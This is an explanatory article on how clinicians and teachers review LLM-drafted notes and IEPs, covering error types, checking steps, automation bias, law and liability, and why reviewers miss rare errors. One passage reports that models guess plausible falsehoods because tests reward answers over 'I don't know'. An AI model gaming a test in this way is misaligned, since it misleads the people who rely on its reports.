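# Human review of AI-generated content in clinics and schools: how it is done, what it catches and what it misses

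## What AI drafts for clinics and schools, and what a reviewer must check

In human review of AI-generated content, a qualified person checks text that an AI system has written before anyone acts on it. In clinics and schools the system is usually a large language model (LLM), which has learned from large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a request. A doctor might ask one to write up a consultation, or a special education teacher might ask for a summary of what a pupil can and cannot yet do. The output is a draft for the practitioner to check, edit and sign. Human-in-the-loop review is the general term for requiring a person to check an AI output, and allowing them to change or reject it, before it takes effect.

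AI drafting is already common in American special education, where much of the paperwork goes into the individualized education program (IEP), the written plan of goals and services that US law requires for a pupil who receives special education. In a survey by the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, 57% of special education teachers had used AI during the 2024–25 school year to help with IEPs or with accommodation plans for disabled pupils, up from 39% a year earlier, and about 15% had used it to write such documents in full (Blad, 2025, *Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns*). The survey reached only 275 special education teachers, so the percentages are approximate. *How AI Tools Halved This District’s IEP Prep Time* (Peetz Stephens, 2026) describes Mesquite, a Texas district of about 38,000 students, where teachers report that an AI tool has cut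 the time for one IEP from as much as three hours to about 45 minutes. That time also has to include checking the draft. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes psychologists using AI for session notes, clinical reports and treatment planning.

### How an LLM writes a draft

Developers build an LLM in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns the statistical patterns of a very large body of text, until it can estimate which words are likely to come next. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions and give answers people find helpful. To write a pupil's profile, the model starts from the teacher's request and any records the teacher supplies, then adds likely words one after another. The records make accurate sentences much more likely, but the model can still produce a plausible sentence that is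 false.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain mathematically why models produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. They prove that a pretrained model's error rate at writing valid statements is at least about twice its error rate at judging whether a given statement is valid, apart from some correction terms that are usually small. Models seldom misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays have no pattern to learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. In May 2025 the researchers asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, with instructions to answer only if the date was known, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

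A model can't work out a pupil's reading score from general patterns, any more than it can work out a birthday. The score has to come from the pupil's file, and if it isn't there, the draft should leave a gap. Post-training does not reliably teach models to do this. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess can only help the model's test score.

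A drafting tool can be designed to show missing information instead of filling it in. Mesquite's tool highlights the parts of an IEP that a teacher has left blank. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, tested different instructions for turning mock consultations into clinical notes, starting from those in their own company's product. One revision, which among other changes had the model mark missing information as "unknown", cut serious hallucinations from four to one across 25 notes. Another seemed just as sensible, but serious hallucinations rose to 25 when the model first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from it. A reviewer therefore cannot judge a draft by how careful the process behind it sounds.

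*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes a proof that every LLM will hallucinate on some inputs, along with evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. Because the proof covers all conceivable inputs, it gives no error rate for IEPs or clinic notes, but it does suggest that some checking will remain necessary.

A reviewer can tell little about a draft's accuracy from its style. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that models present invented content in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else, and that readers can mistake polish for reliability.

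Fluent text can also be generic. A model that favors likely wording will tend to describe a typical pupil, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite randomized experiments in which people who wrote with an LLM produced less varied ideas and more similar phrasing. Generic plans long predate LLMs. The software that many teachers use for IEPs has long offered drop-down menus of ready-made goals. Olivia Coleman, a special education researcher who is reviewing 1,100 IEPs from before the arrival of consumer AI, told Blad that repeated language and objectives often show which plans the same teacher wrote. One mother quoted in GovTech's *AI for IEPs* received a plan for her son that used another boy's name throughout, from a teacher who had more than 35 plans to write.

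### Profiles, goals and recommendations

An IEP contains all three kinds of content that matter here: a profile, goals and recommendations. The federal regulation, the U.S. Department of Education's *Sec. 300.320 Definition of individualized education program*, requires a statement of the child's present levels of achievement and functioning, and measurable annual goals. The Center for Parent Information and Resources' *IEP as a blueprint for the student's education* lists both, along with the services and supports that the school will provide. Clinical documents have close counterparts to all three.

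A profile summarizes a person's history, strengths and needs. For an invented fourth-grade pupil called Nora, it might include the sentence "Nora reads slowly but understands stories well when she hears them." In a clinic, the history section of a consultation note serves the same purpose, and the drafting tool is often an ambient scribe, which listens to the consultation and writes the note. Writing such a summary takes judgment. *For the record*, a review of these tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, distinguishes transcription, which only has to be faithful to what people said, from writing the record, which requires deciding what is relevant and what can safely be left out.

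A goal sets out what the person should be able to do, and by when: "By May, Nora will read a fourth-grade passage aloud at 90 words correct per minute." A speech therapist might write a similar goal for a child's sentence length. Many practitioners use the SMART criteria, which say a goal should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. LLMs are good at writing goals that meet these criteria. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) reports an experiment on people's personal goals, not IEPs, in which an LLM judge (a language model that checks or scores text) gave AI-written goals an average of 4.69 on the criteria, against 3.70 for goals that people wrote themselves. Human raters who scored 90 of the goals found the same advantage. But at follow-up people felt less committed to the AI-written goals (4.35 against 5.67) and less ownership of them (4.23 against 5.84), so a goal can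 meet the criteria and still be a poor one for the person who has to pursue it.

A recommendation proposes what to do or conclude. It may be a diagnosis, a treatment or a teaching strategy, such as "Give Nora written copies of spoken instructions." Sánchez (2026) observes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that a laboratory analyzer supplies a measurement for the clinician to interpret, whereas AI systems supply the interpretation. The reviewer therefore has to check the reasons for a recommendation as well as the facts. US law partly reflects this. According to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), software that gives recommendations to clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, it lets them independently review the basis of each recommendation.

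### Four kinds of error in one profile

Everything in the following example is invented. Nora's school file contains these facts. She is nine and reads 62 words correct per minute on a fourth-grade passage. When an adult reads the passage to her, she answers eight of ten questions correctly. She has hearing loss in her left ear and wears a hearing aid. From the back of the classroom she often misses spoken instructions. She reads willingly to one adult but cries when she has to read in front of the class. From this file, an LLM produces the following draft:

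> Nora is nine, is in fourth grade and reads 82 words correct per minute. She understands stories well when an adult reads to her. Reading aloud to classmates builds fluency. Nora often misses spoken instructions from the back of the classroom, which points to a difficulty with attention.

**Added or altered content.** The profile in the draft gives Nora's reading rate as 82 words a minute, but the file has 62. Researchers call this kind of error a commission. It makes the goal of 90 words a minute look modest, when Nora would have to gain 28. Researchers often divide this category further. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of summaries for newborns leaving intensive care, distinguishes facts with no support in the record from facts that contradict it. Of the 191 hallucinated sentences that Asgari and colleagues found in 450 notes, 82 were fabrications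 and 56 were negations, many of which reversed what the doctor or patient had said.

Leaving out the hearing loss is an **omission**. It doesn't make any sentence in the draft wrong, so a teacher who checks each line against the file could approve them all and miss the gap. To find an omission, a reviewer has to start from the file and check whether the relevant information is in the draft. Asgari and colleagues had their doctors check in both directions. The doctors looked in the transcript for evidence of each sentence in the note, then checked whether the note covered each clinically relevant sentence in the transcript.

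The notes in that exercise contained 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, where "major" means that the error could change diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. A hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major (44% against 16.7%), but there were far more omissions. A reviewer who looked only for invented facts would have been looking for the smaller group of major errors. These proportions may not hold for other tools, because the notes came from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports that hallucination rates across studies of medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%.

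The types of error also depend on the task. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* tested five scribes on simulated visits, and about three quarters of the errors were omissions. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* examined existing notes that an LLM had reworded in everyday language. It found no omissions, but it did find misread clinical meanings and statements credited to the wrong person. The difference may arise because a summary, unlike a rewording, has to leave out most of its source.

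**A draft can be true and still not fit the person.** Reading aloud to classmates builds fluency for most children, but it is bad advice for Nora. A reviewer who checks only for false statements will pass it, and only someone who knows Nora, or who reads the file with her in mind, will object. Andrea Harkins-Brown, a special education specialist at Johns Hopkins University, drew a related distinction for GovTech between procedural compliance, the "nuts and bolts" of an IEP, and substantive compliance, which means that the IEP reflects what the child needs. Fit also depends on the setting. School speech therapists have to tie their goals to state standards and access to the curriculum, as *Retrieval-Augmented Generation of Pediatric Speech-Language Pathology vignettes* (2025) explains, so a goal that suits a hospital clinic may not suit a school.

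**A draft can draw a wrong inference from correct facts.** Nora does miss instructions from the back of the room. The draft attributes this to attention, but the hearing loss recorded in her file is a much better explanation. Clinical researchers find the same kind of failure in AI diagnoses. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* has separate error categories for ignoring key clues, misinterpreting them and reasoning badly about the diagnosis. Because Nora's draft also omits the hearing loss, an attention difficulty looks like a reasonable conclusion, and a colleague who saw only the draft would have little reason to question it.

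### What it means to catch an error

Two measures describe how well a reviewer does. The catch rate is the share of errors that the reviewer finds. The false alarm rate is the share of sound drafts that the reviewer flags. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer who rejected every draft would catch every error but also flag every sound draft.

Suppose a teacher receives 100 drafts, ten of which contain one serious error each. A careful teacher finds eight of the ten errors and wrongly flags nine of the 90 sound drafts. The teacher's catch rate is 80%, the false alarm rate is 10%, and 89 of the 100 decisions are right. A colleague who signs all 100 without reading them has a catch rate of zero but makes the right decision on 90. When most drafts are sound, a count of correct decisions can favor a reviewer who checks nothing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people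 who go along with an accurate system will perform well, but this does not show that they can tell its good advice from its bad.

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that one should have rejected, and under-reliance means rejecting output that was correct. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that over-reliance is a behavior, not an attitude. Trust encourages it, but so does a wish to save time. A teacher with 35 plans to finish may sign a draft without trusting it much.

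Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and discount evidence against it, is one explanation for over-reliance. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that it can erode a user's ability to exercise meaningful control over a system. A teacher who remembers Nora's hearing aid but still accepts the draft's claim of an attention difficulty, because it is stated so plainly, would be showing automation bias.

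In studies of drafts, an omission is something missing from the text, but research on automation bias uses the word for a person's error. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system whose alerts were sometimes wrong. A student made an "omission error" by failing to notice a dangerous prescription, for instance because no alert appeared, and a "commission error" by withholding a safe drug because of a false alert. Both kinds of omission can occur in one case. If a tool highlights empty boxes in an IEP but doesn't warn that the student's hearing loss is missing, the draft contains an omission, and a teacher who takes the lack of a warning as a sign that all is well commits an omission error.

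Researchers can calculate a catch rate only if they know where the errors are. In cancer screening they often can, because missed tumors are often found later. In a Swedish mammography trial that Sánchez reviews, readers with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers and readers without it caught 73.8%, with a false alarm rate of 1.5% in both groups. Schools and clinics rarely learn later which errors they missed in the drafts they signed. The signature on Nora's profile shows that someone approved the draft, but it would look the same whether the teacher had compared the profile with the file or only glanced at it. The central question about human review is whether approval also means that someone found the errors. To answer it, researchers often plant errors in drafts and count how many the reviewers find.

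## How practitioners are told to check a draft, and who answers for it

No single check finds all four kinds of error in a draft like Nora's. Published advice on checking is scattered and often brief, but combined it amounts to five steps.

1. Compare each statement with the source record. This finds added or altered content, such as a rate of 82 words a minute where Nora's file has 62. If a statement has no source at all, the reviewer should treat it as an error until someone finds evidence for it, however plausible it sounds.
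2. Test the draft against domain knowledge. The file confirms that Nora misses spoken instructions, but a teacher has to know that hearing loss can cause this as easily as poor attention can. This step finds wrong inferences, as well as doses or targets that an expert would recognize as unrealistic.
3. Ask whether the draft fits this person. Reading aloud to classmates helps many children, but Nora cries when she has to do it.
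4. List what the draft should contain, then look for it. The list should come from the record and from what such a document normally covers. This is the step that finds omissions.
5. Edit and sign. One correction often calls for another. A teacher who corrects Nora's reading rate also has to reconsider the goal that rests on it.

The fourth step probably works best before the reviewer has read the draft, because a fluent summary makes it harder to think of what is missing. Sánchez describes a similar habit in diagnosis, where the doctor forms hypotheses before consulting the AI system and then treats its answer as one piece of evidence. Sánchez offers this as an ideal, not as a tested method.

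### A reading goal with an invented baseline

Leo, another invented pupil, is in fourth grade and receives special education for reading. His teacher asks an LLM for a reading goal and gets this draft:

> Leo currently reads 60 words correct per minute on fourth-grade passages. In 30 weeks, he will read 90 words correct per minute on passages at the same level.

The goal looks sensible, and a teacher who checked it only against domain knowledge would sign it. Leo would have to gain 30 words in 30 weeks, or 1.0 word a week. That is between the realistic rate of 0.85 and the ambitious rate of 1.1 for fourth graders in a well-known norm that Lynn Fuchs and colleagues published in 1993. The goal is also specific, measurable and time-bound.

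But the figure of 60 appears nowhere in Leo's file. The file has three timed readings from September, with scores of 33, 35 and 38, and his teacher uses the middle score as the baseline. The weekly gain he needs is therefore:

(90 − 35) ÷ 30 ≈ 1.8 words a week

That is about two-thirds more than the ambitious rate. With the right baseline, the teacher can use the norm to set a better goal. After 30 weeks, the realistic rate would bring Leo to about 60 words a minute, which is the baseline given in the draft, and the ambitious rate would bring him to 68. His team could still aim higher, since a pupil who is far behind needs faster growth to catch up. They would then have to plan more intensive teaching, which the original draft gave them no reason to do.

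Suppose instead that the teacher signs the draft and Leo then gains the 30 words it called for. He finishes at 65 and misses the goal. Measured from the false baseline, he seems to have gained only five words in 30 weeks, and the team may abandon teaching that was working.

The other steps turn up two more problems. Leo stammers, according to his file, so a timed test of reading aloud may understate how well he reads, and another measure might suit him better. The draft also leaves out how the school will measure his progress and when it will report that progress. Federal regulations require both in every IEP.

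### Checklists for goals, plans and discharge documents

The SMART criteria are the most familiar checklist for goals. Yuan and Hart Barnett (2026), in *Developing Quality IEP Goals in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, show teachers how to prompt ChatGPT for SMART goals, using a first-grade pupil with autism as their example. They also want a person to oversee the process, the IEP team to review the goals, and the goals to match educational standards. A reviewer using the criteria alone would not have caught Leo's baseline. The reviewer can tell from the wording whether a goal is specific, measurable and time-bound, but needs the pupil's record to judge whether it is achievable and relevant.

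Casey Celeste, a special education teacher interviewed in Edutopia's *Staying Human While Using AI for IEPs* (2026), leaves out the child's name but gives ChatGPT everything else she knows about the child, including reading level, recent test data and notes on what frustrates the child. She then asks for a goal based on that information. This leaves fewer gaps for the model to fill, and she has just reviewed the facts she will check the draft against. It does not protect her from facts she has misremembered.

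A study by Danielle Waterfield, a University of Virginia researcher, found AI-drafted IEP goals about as good as teachers' goals. She still advises teachers to go back and forth with the tool until the goal is individualized and they could carry it out in class. Teachers may lack the expertise to do this. Edutopia cites a 2024 study in which more than half of special educators did not feel ready to write an IEP independently when they finished their training. A teacher who isn't ready to write an IEP may also struggle to see what is wrong with one written by an LLM.

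Team review can supply some of the missing expertise. Under the federal regulations, an IEP team includes the child's parents, a special education teacher, usually a general education teacher, a representative of the school district and someone who can interpret the evaluation results. Each can notice different problems. Nora's parents would notice at once that the draft left out her hearing aid, and the person who tested her would know her reading score. The regulations also list matters that every team must consider, including the communication needs of a child who is deaf or hard of hearing, and a reviewer can check the draft against that list for omissions. But if everyone at the meeting reads only the AI draft, the whole team may approve the same mistake.

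Hospitals have developed more detailed forms. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* (Pelizzari, Savardi and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for a study of 200 heart and kidney patients in Brescia, Italy. Data collection began on 29 May 2026. An AI system turns each patient's discharge report and a recording of the discharge interview into a simpler document, suited to how well the patient understands health information. The treating physician then checks the document for seven categories of error.

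| Category | Examples in the protocol |
|---|---|
| Factual errors | A wrong diagnosis, dose, test result, allergy or follow-up plan |
| Omissions | Missing therapy instructions, warnings or appointments |
| Hallucinations | A therapy that neither the report nor the interview mentions |
| Linguistic issues | Overcomplex terms, ambiguity, or simplification that makes an instruction unsafe |
| Contradictions | Sections that disagree with each other or with the discharge report |
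| Presentation errors | Steps in an illogical order, or disconnected content |
| Formatting errors | Faults in the document's format |

The physician rates each error from 1 (not at all severe) to 5 (extremely severe) and records whether it came from the source documents. If the discharge report contains the wrong dose, a draft can match it and still endanger the patient. The physician classifies the document as suitable, suitable with minor corrections or not suitable, and the hospital withholds any that are not suitable.

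None of the seven categories specifically covers a wrong conclusion drawn from correct facts, like the attention difficulty in Nora's profile. A physician could record one as a factual error, but the form doesn't prompt anyone to look for it. The protocol gives more help with omissions. A second AI output lists gaps and inconsistencies between the written report and the interview, so the physician has something to start from besides the draft. Pelizzari and colleagues also have a separate panel of experts review a sample of documents at three points in the study, which could reveal errors that the treating physicians missed.

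### Official guidance on AI scribes

Most practitioners have no such form. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analyzed 74 English-language documents from governments, regulators and health services to find out what official bodies ask of practitioners. Only 13 dealt directly with AI scribes or AI-written clinical notes. The other 61 covered related subjects such as medical devices, privacy and public-sector AI. The search ended on 10 May 2026.

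Atiku read each document in full and labelled passages with 17 codes, including verification, consent and incident reporting. Atiku then rechecked the sources and removed 344 of the 714 labels because no passage properly supported them. Atiku coded the documents alone, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would have agreed. The selection also leaves out membership bodies such as the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners, because they cannot regulate doctors. Their publications may contain some of the most practical advice on checking.

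The documents on scribes all require a clinician to check the note, but they define the check differently. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health treats it as a matter of authorship, with the clinician confirming that the note is "true, accurate, and complete". Ontario's privacy commissioner treats it as a control on the record system, which should flag unreviewed text and block its disclosure. Manitoba's health service wants the note labelled with the scribe that generated it. Manitoba's medical regulator, in broader advice on AI, requires doctors to "verify and validate" AI content before it enters the record.

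The documents also differ on which errors to look for. Australia's safety commission gives examples such as invented diagnoses, missing treatment steps and "mediation" in place of "medication". A Welsh health board is concerned about reversals such as "does" for "does not". NHS England adds automation bias, a fault in the reviewer rather than the note.

Atiku found that the professional standards do not specify what the clinician should compare the note with. It could be memory, the transcript, the audio, the rest of the patient's record or the patient's own account. A doctor who checks a note from memory at the end of the day may miss a symptom the note left out, which the transcript would show in seconds. Privacy rules can limit the options. NHS Scotland wants scribes to delete session data automatically unless there is a legal or operational reason to keep them, so a later auditor may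 have nothing to compare the note with.

Another gap is that few of the documents on scribes say how long a careful review should take or how clinics should make time for it. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and spends three minutes checking each note needs an hour a day for checking. A doctor who has learned a tool's usual mistakes may also have to learn new ones after an update. An NHS testing center in south-west England found errors in summaries from every product it tested, and found that accuracy changed as suppliers updated their software.

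Atiku calls this arrangement a "drafting fiction", by analogy with a legal fiction, in which people agree to treat something as true for a practical purpose. Everyone treats the AI's text as provisional until a clinician approves it, and as the clinician's record after that. The convention is useful because hospitals can promise patients that a professional reviews every note, and regulators know whom to hold responsible. But the approved text becomes the official record even if the clinician missed every error in it. Atiku therefore recommends defining a standard for reasonable checking and giving clinicians protected time to meet it. The analysis covers what official bodies have written, so it cannot show how carefully clinicians check.

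### Laws on oversight in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general legal duty of human review. Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which developers must design so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the hospital or school using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

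Many drafting tools may fall outside these duties. In education, the high-risk list includes AI that assesses the level of education a person should receive, so it could cover a tool that recommends a pupil's placement but not one that tidies a teacher's notes. In healthcare, the high-risk category includes AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as education, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI in products such as medical devices.

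Under American law, software that makes recommendations to clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it lets them review the basis for those recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce device rules merely because software offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This may make software simpler to use, but it also gives the clinician no alternatives to compare. The exemption does not require anyone to show that clinicians actually review the basis for a recommendation.

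US special education law has no equivalent rule for AI. The federal regulations on IEPs date from 2006 and set the same requirements whether a teacher or an LLM writes the first draft. The team must consider the child's strengths, the parents' concerns, the latest evaluation and the child's academic, developmental and functional needs, and it must review the plan at least once a year. In *Endrew F.* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a plan must be reasonably calculated to let the child make progress appropriate to that child's circumstances. A generic plan could fail this test even if every sentence in it were true, whether it came from an AI or a drop-down menu.

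Under NHS England's April 2025 guidance, AI that summarizes consultations is likely to qualify as a medical device, while AI that only transcribes them probably does not. But in August 2026, NHS organizations were using 27 AI scribes, and none was regulated as a medical device, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. With no regulator testing the scribes as medical devices, the clinicians who use them bear more of the responsibility for finding errors.

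### Liability for an error that the reviewer missed

Suppose a scribe writes 50 milligrams where the doctor said 15, the doctor signs the note, and the patient comes to harm. In England, the patient would probably sue for negligence, and would have to prove that the doctor's care fell below a reasonable standard and that this caused the harm. Under the *Bolam* test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion supports what the doctor did. A later case, *Bolitho*, added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis.

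English courts have not yet settled how these tests apply to AI. NHS Resolution (2026), which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, wrote in September that no relevant case law had clarified the standard of care with AI tools. It asked NHS organizations to report potential claims early because such claims are still relatively new. In *When AI Comes To The Coroner's Court* (2026), the law firm Weightmans expected in November that coroners, who investigate unexplained deaths, would soon begin to raise concerns about AI. It expects them to ask, among other things, what level of human oversight the hospital intended.

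The most detailed guidance so far is a legal statement on AI harms published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology. Its central conclusion is that existing law is flexible enough to deal with such disputes, though the law firm Stevens & Bolton points out that the statement does not bind courts. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies the statement to medicine. Clinicians risk a finding of negligence if they do not properly oversee an AI system's output or do not understand the tool well enough to use it with reasonable care. In some cases they might also be negligent for not using AI, for example if a radiologist ignores a system that is good at finding tumors.

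The NHS trust, the organization that runs a hospital, is responsible as well as the clinician. It owes patients a duty of care that it cannot delegate, so it is unlikely to escape liability by blaming a faulty tool, and it is also liable for its employees' negligence. If it has to pay damages, it may be able to recover some of the money from the developer, through its contract or under a 1978 law on sharing liability. NHS Resolution considers claims against the treating NHS organization far more likely than claims against developers, and its schemes cover negligence in NHS care that involves AI. If an NHS doctor misses an error, the state may therefore pay the damages, but the doctor may still face questions about the decision.

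The patient's position is hardest when the doctor checks with reasonable care and still misses an error, because the doctor may not have been negligent and the patient may have to claim against the developer instead. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 can make producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but it does not clearly cover software on its own. Clyde & Co suggest that AI built into a scanner might count as a product while a chatbot might not. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review the definition of a product.

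American lawyers start from a similar position. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* gives the example of an AI scribe that invents a critical note, and a physician who fails to catch it before a fatal misdiagnosis. This would be an ordinary malpractice claim, but the physician's insurance may not cover it, because at least one insurer has drafted a professional liability exclusion for any claim involving generative AI. Liability is also less clear if the false note triggers a prescription automatically, with no human error in between.

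The main legal duty for an IEP falls on the school district. Parents who think a plan does not meet their child's needs can ask for a due process hearing, where an independent officer hears their dispute with the district. They usually seek a corrected plan or extra services, not damages from the teacher who drafted it. Leo's parents would have to notice the false baseline in his plan before they could challenge it.

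### The argument over blame

Medical Protection, a nonprofit that supports and defends doctors, argues that current law puts too much responsibility on reviewers. Its *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) calls for new legislation to protect clinicians whose decisions are influenced by AI. Medical Protection, quoted in Phillips's *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (2026), argues that a clinician who rejects good AI advice may face a negligence claim, while one who follows bad advice may become the "liability sink", the obvious person to sue, despite having little control over the system or insight into how it works. Medical Protection has a professional interest in limiting doctors' liability, but the problem is real, and contracts can make it worse. In response to draft Irish guidance on AI in healthcare, Medical Protection pointed out that AI suppliers sometimes limit or exclude their own responsibility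 for how their systems perform, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability 'gap' in AI health guidance* (2026).

The usual argument for human review is that someone has to exercise professional judgment, and only a person can answer for it. An AI system has no legal personality, so a court cannot hold it liable. The Medical Council of New Zealand reminds doctors that they cannot transfer their registration to an AI system. According to Sánchez, one licensed person is accountable for a clinician's own reasoning, but accountability for AI advice is spread across developers, hospitals and users. A patient who finds an error in a note needs someone who can explain and correct it. A named reviewer also has a reason to refuse a bad draft. Phillips defends negligence law because it lets a court ask who owed a duty in each case and what standard that person should have met, whereas strict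 liability would fall on the manufacturer.

The two positions are easier to reconcile for some errors than for others. Leo's teacher had his file and could have found the false baseline in a minute, so it seems fair to expect her to. A doctor with no transcript, no time and no warning that an update has changed the scribe's usual errors is much less able to catch a mistake, and the hospital and the developer had more power to prevent it. The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare moved in this direction in September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*, its 44 recommendations include staff training and clear contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers about who is responsible for what.

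Better records would also help to separate careless review from careful review that failed. NHS Resolution advises organizations to keep audit trails of how clinicians considered AI output and why they followed or overrode it. Clyde & Co wants clinicians who consult chatbots to record the prompt, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. Keeping these records takes still more time, but it gives a court more evidence than a signature does. If tests showed that most careful doctors miss a certain kind of error, a doctor who missed it would have a stronger defense, and the patient would have more reason to ask why the hospital had relied on review to catch it.

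## What human review can be expected to achieve

Reviewers miss some errors and occasionally add new ones. A simple formula combines the two:

errors remaining = number of drafts × error rate × (1 − catch rate) + sound drafts that the reviewer spoils

Suppose a hospital's doctors check 1,000 drafts, 100 of which contain a serious error, and catch a third of those errors. About 67 faulty drafts get through. If a better model reduces the number of faulty drafts to 20 and the doctors still catch a third, about 13 get through. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) starts from the same calculation in its theory of how to pay people who check AI output.

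A doctor can introduce an error into a sound draft, for instance by "correcting" a dose from memory. Suppose this happens to 1% of sound drafts. At the 10% error rate, it adds nine bad drafts to the 67. At the 2% rate, it adds about ten, for a total of 23, compared with 20 without review. With these invented numbers, review does more harm than good when the error rate is below about 3%, unless the errors doctors catch are more serious than the ones they introduce.

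The share of errors that reviewers catch can also vary with the size of the error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors overall and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ratings. They caught 29% of the errors when the rating was two points off and 55% when it was four points off.

The number of errors that get past review also depends on the number of drafts. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because AI has sped up development. Even if better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half (3 × ½ = 1.5). A clinic that uses an AI scribe to see more patients could have the same problem.

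### Why rare errors are easier to miss

The estimate of 13 remaining errors assumes that reviewers stay just as good at finding errors as errors become rarer. Experiments on visual search suggest they may not. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory study in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of trials contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

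Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar difference among experts. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of all the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in one session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. The radiologists knew that the second reading was an experiment, so prevalence was not the only difference. But one would expect them to take more care with patients they thought were real.

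*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible causes of the low-prevalence effect. People who rarely find a target may stop looking sooner, demand stronger evidence before they call something a target, or pay less attention to the features that would identify one. Simple remedies have mostly failed. The effect persisted when researchers made people wait before answering and when they showed people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at.

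These percentages come from people searching images, so they may not apply to a teacher reading a draft profile. Older vigilance research is even less like reading, because the signals in those experiments appeared only briefly. A draft stays in view until the reader moves on, as does a screening image, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Studies of people monitoring automated systems are closer to AI review in one respect, because the person is checking a machine's work. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people noticed more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

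A particular kind of error can also be much rarer than errors in general. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used data from millions of searches in a smartphone app about airport security, and found that players were very poor at spotting items that hardly ever appeared. If 2% of a school's drafts contain a serious error, perhaps one draft in several thousand would leave out a pupil's hearing loss, and most teachers would never have seen such an omission.

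Even so, a better model should usually leave fewer errors overall. If the doctors' catch rate fell from a third to a tenth, 18 of the 20 faulty drafts would get through, still far fewer than 67. The low-prevalence effect matters most when a hospital relies on review to stop a rare error that could kill someone.

### How much checking is worth the effort

Reviewers may also check less because checking seems less worthwhile. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who weighs the time spent checking against the time a missed error would take up later. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to sort out if missed. In this model, checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that rate, the best policy is to check until only 0.85% of drafts still contain an undetected error.

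When 10% of drafts contain an error, this worker spends about 12 minutes checking each draft and catches 92% of the errors. When 2% do, the worker spends about four minutes on each and catches 58%. Either way, eight or nine drafts in every 1,000 go out with an error. A better model saves this worker time but doesn't make the finished drafts more accurate, until it is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile.

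A worker who trusts the model too much does worse. Suppose the true error rate is 10% but the worker believes it is 1%, and so checks each draft for less than a minute and lets through ten times as many errors. The worker appears to save about 12 minutes a draft, but Lijo puts the net loss at 33.5 minutes once the missed errors are counted. Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer, not on people. When the AI reviewer was told that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

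The exact numbers depend on assuming that each extra minute of checking has the same chance of revealing a remaining error. Under other assumptions, the share of missed errors varies with the quality of the model, but reviewers who trust the model too much still tend to work faster and do a worse job.

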